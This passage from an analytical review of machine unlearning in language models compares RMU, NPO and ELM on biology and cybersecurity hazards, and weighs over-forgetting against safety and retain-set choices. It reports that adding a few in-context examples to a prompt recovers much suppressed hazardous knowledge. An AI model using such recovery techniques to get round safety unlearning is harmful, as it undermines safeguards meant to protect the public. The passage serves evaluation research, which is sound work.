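|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | None | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | None | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | None | 44.4 | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
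| | ELM | 30.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| | NPO | 36.2 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 77 |

RMU applied to Zephyr is the clearest example of hidden damage. Accuracy fell by about one point on MMLU and three points on related subjects, but by 51 points on harmless questions near the target. Even a test of college biology was too broad to show this loss.

Only some of Diamant and colleagues' results support their description of the general scores as largely stable. RMU took 20 points off Llama's MMLU score in biology, and in cybersecurity it reduced the score to 23%, slightly below chance. A tester using only MMLU would have rejected both models. General scores therefore detect a badly damaged model and fail mainly when the damage is local. The comparison also favours MMLU somewhat, because Diamant and colleagues used it to choose the settings for the models they trained themselves.

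The new questions also have weaknesses. Before unlearning, Llama answered all 100 harmless biology questions correctly but only 69% of the hazardous ones, so the harmless questions may be easier or their wording may contain clues. If there are clues, scores may have fallen after unlearning partly because the model lost the ability to use them. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Still, with 100 questions the margin of error is about ten points, far too small to explain a fall from 98 to 47.

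Users also mix subjects in one prompt. A student might ask how Morvand's bat virus enters human cells and, in the same message, how laboratories dispose of gloves. According to Diamant and colleagues, BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu and others, tests such cases by joining a question the model should not answer to one that it should. Thaker and colleagues had found that methods often treated both halves alike. A model may fail this test because the forbidden half disrupts its answer to the harmless half, even if it would answer the harmless question well on its own. A company would need both this test and the questions near the target, which contain no forbidden half, so failure on them points to lost or suppressed knowledge of ordinary science.

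### Does danger justify more damage?

Over-forgetting arguably matters less for a hazardous field than for personal data. Helping one person build a weapon could be catastrophic, whereas a student who gets no answer about virus classification can open a textbook. A company can also give vetted researchers the original model. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this reasoning when they chose a filter that removed too much.

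When unlearning personal data damages what the model should keep, the harm falls on particular people who didn't request the deletion. If forgetting Morvand makes the model invent a career for her co-author, the co-author has grounds to complain, and the company can hardly justify the error as necessary to prevent a disaster. Removing too much about a person can also reveal that they asked to be forgotten, a risk that doesn't arise with virology.

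But the argument holds only if more damage makes a model safer. Diamant and colleagues tested this by attacking the unlearned models with automatically generated prompts and with manipulative conversations. On Llama, the results for RMU fit the assumption. It did the most damage near the target in biology, and the best attack recovered only 28% of the hazardous answers, about what guessing would give. On Zephyr, the company would have lost more ordinary biology and got less protection by choosing NPO over RMU. The model answered 26% of the harmless questions correctly after NPO and 47% after RMU, while the best attack recovered 52% of the hazardous answers after NPO and 36% after RMU.

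ELM did worse still on Zephyr, lowering the harmless biology score from 98% to 28%. The score rose to 93% when the prompt began with other harmless questions and their answers, so the model still had the knowledge. The same examples raised the hazardous score from 27% to 47%, and ordinary biology questions from MMLU raised it to 56%. This means that an honest user who asks a single question gets a poor answer, and that anyone can recover much of the hazardous knowledge by adding a few examples to the prompt.

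The number of people affected also counts against the claim. Few users will ask about Morvand's co-author, but many ask about infections, and most of them will never qualify for the vetted version. A model that guesses instead of refusing may give a nurse a wrong answer with no warning. Li and colleagues left biosafety procedures out of the knowledge they targeted for removal for a similar reason.

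On balance, the danger of hazardous knowledge justifies losing some ordinary science along with it, though the company would not accept a similar loss of knowledge about a private person's colleagues when making a model forget that person. This holds only where attacks show that the loss makes the hazardous knowledge harder to recover, and where the people who lose the harmless knowledge can get it elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether they can.

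### How much depends on the retain data

A company that finds damage near its target can change the examples it keeps (the retain set) or the algorithm. Chang and Lee tried the same methods with three retain sets, which allows a rough comparison of the two options. The table gives the score on questions with the same structure as those in the forget set, which was 0.77 before unlearning and about 0.37 after gradient ascent or NPO with no retain set.

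| Method | Trained to keep related people | Trained to keep the same profession | Trained to keep the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| NPO with a penalty for drift | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Changing the retain set moved a method's score by 0.15 on average, and changing the method moved it by 0.15 to 0.18, so the two mattered about equally here. The methods that train a model to refuse mostly did much worse with every retain set, and including them makes the choice of method look more important. The choice of retain set mattered most for gradient difference, which did worse with two of the retain sets than gradient ascent did without one. It made almost no difference for NPO with training on the retain set.

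The amount of retain data seems to matter less than its content. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the retain set from 500 general passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. The MMLU score went from 56.6% to 56.0%, with no steady decline in between. Of two measures of knowledge near the target, one rose from 42% to 52% and the other fell from 56% to 48%. When the number of reference points the algorithm uses to steer the model was changed instead, the first measure fell from 42% to 37% and MMLU again stayed almost the same.

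Some apparent effects of the retain data come from how long the training lasted. Bushipaka and colleagues found that the model forgot hardly anything when each of 98 forget questions was paired with one retain question per round, but forgot well when the forget questions were cycled through all 1,801 retain questions. The second procedure, however, uses each forget question about 18 times as often per round. When they ran one of the paired versions for 100 rounds instead of four, the model also forgot well and kept its other knowledge.

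Algorithms can also treat near and distant neighbours differently. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* proposes a two-phase method that first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting less related examples, then repairs the damage to closely related ones. Someone still has to identify the closely related examples, which means finding Morvand's colleagues in her case and deciding what counts as ordinary science in the case of virology.

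*CURaTE* (2026) uses no retain set, on the grounds that collecting enough good examples delays the response to each request. That would suit a company with many requests to answer. The company would still need questions about Morvand's co-authors and about vaccines to test whether the model could answer them after unlearning.
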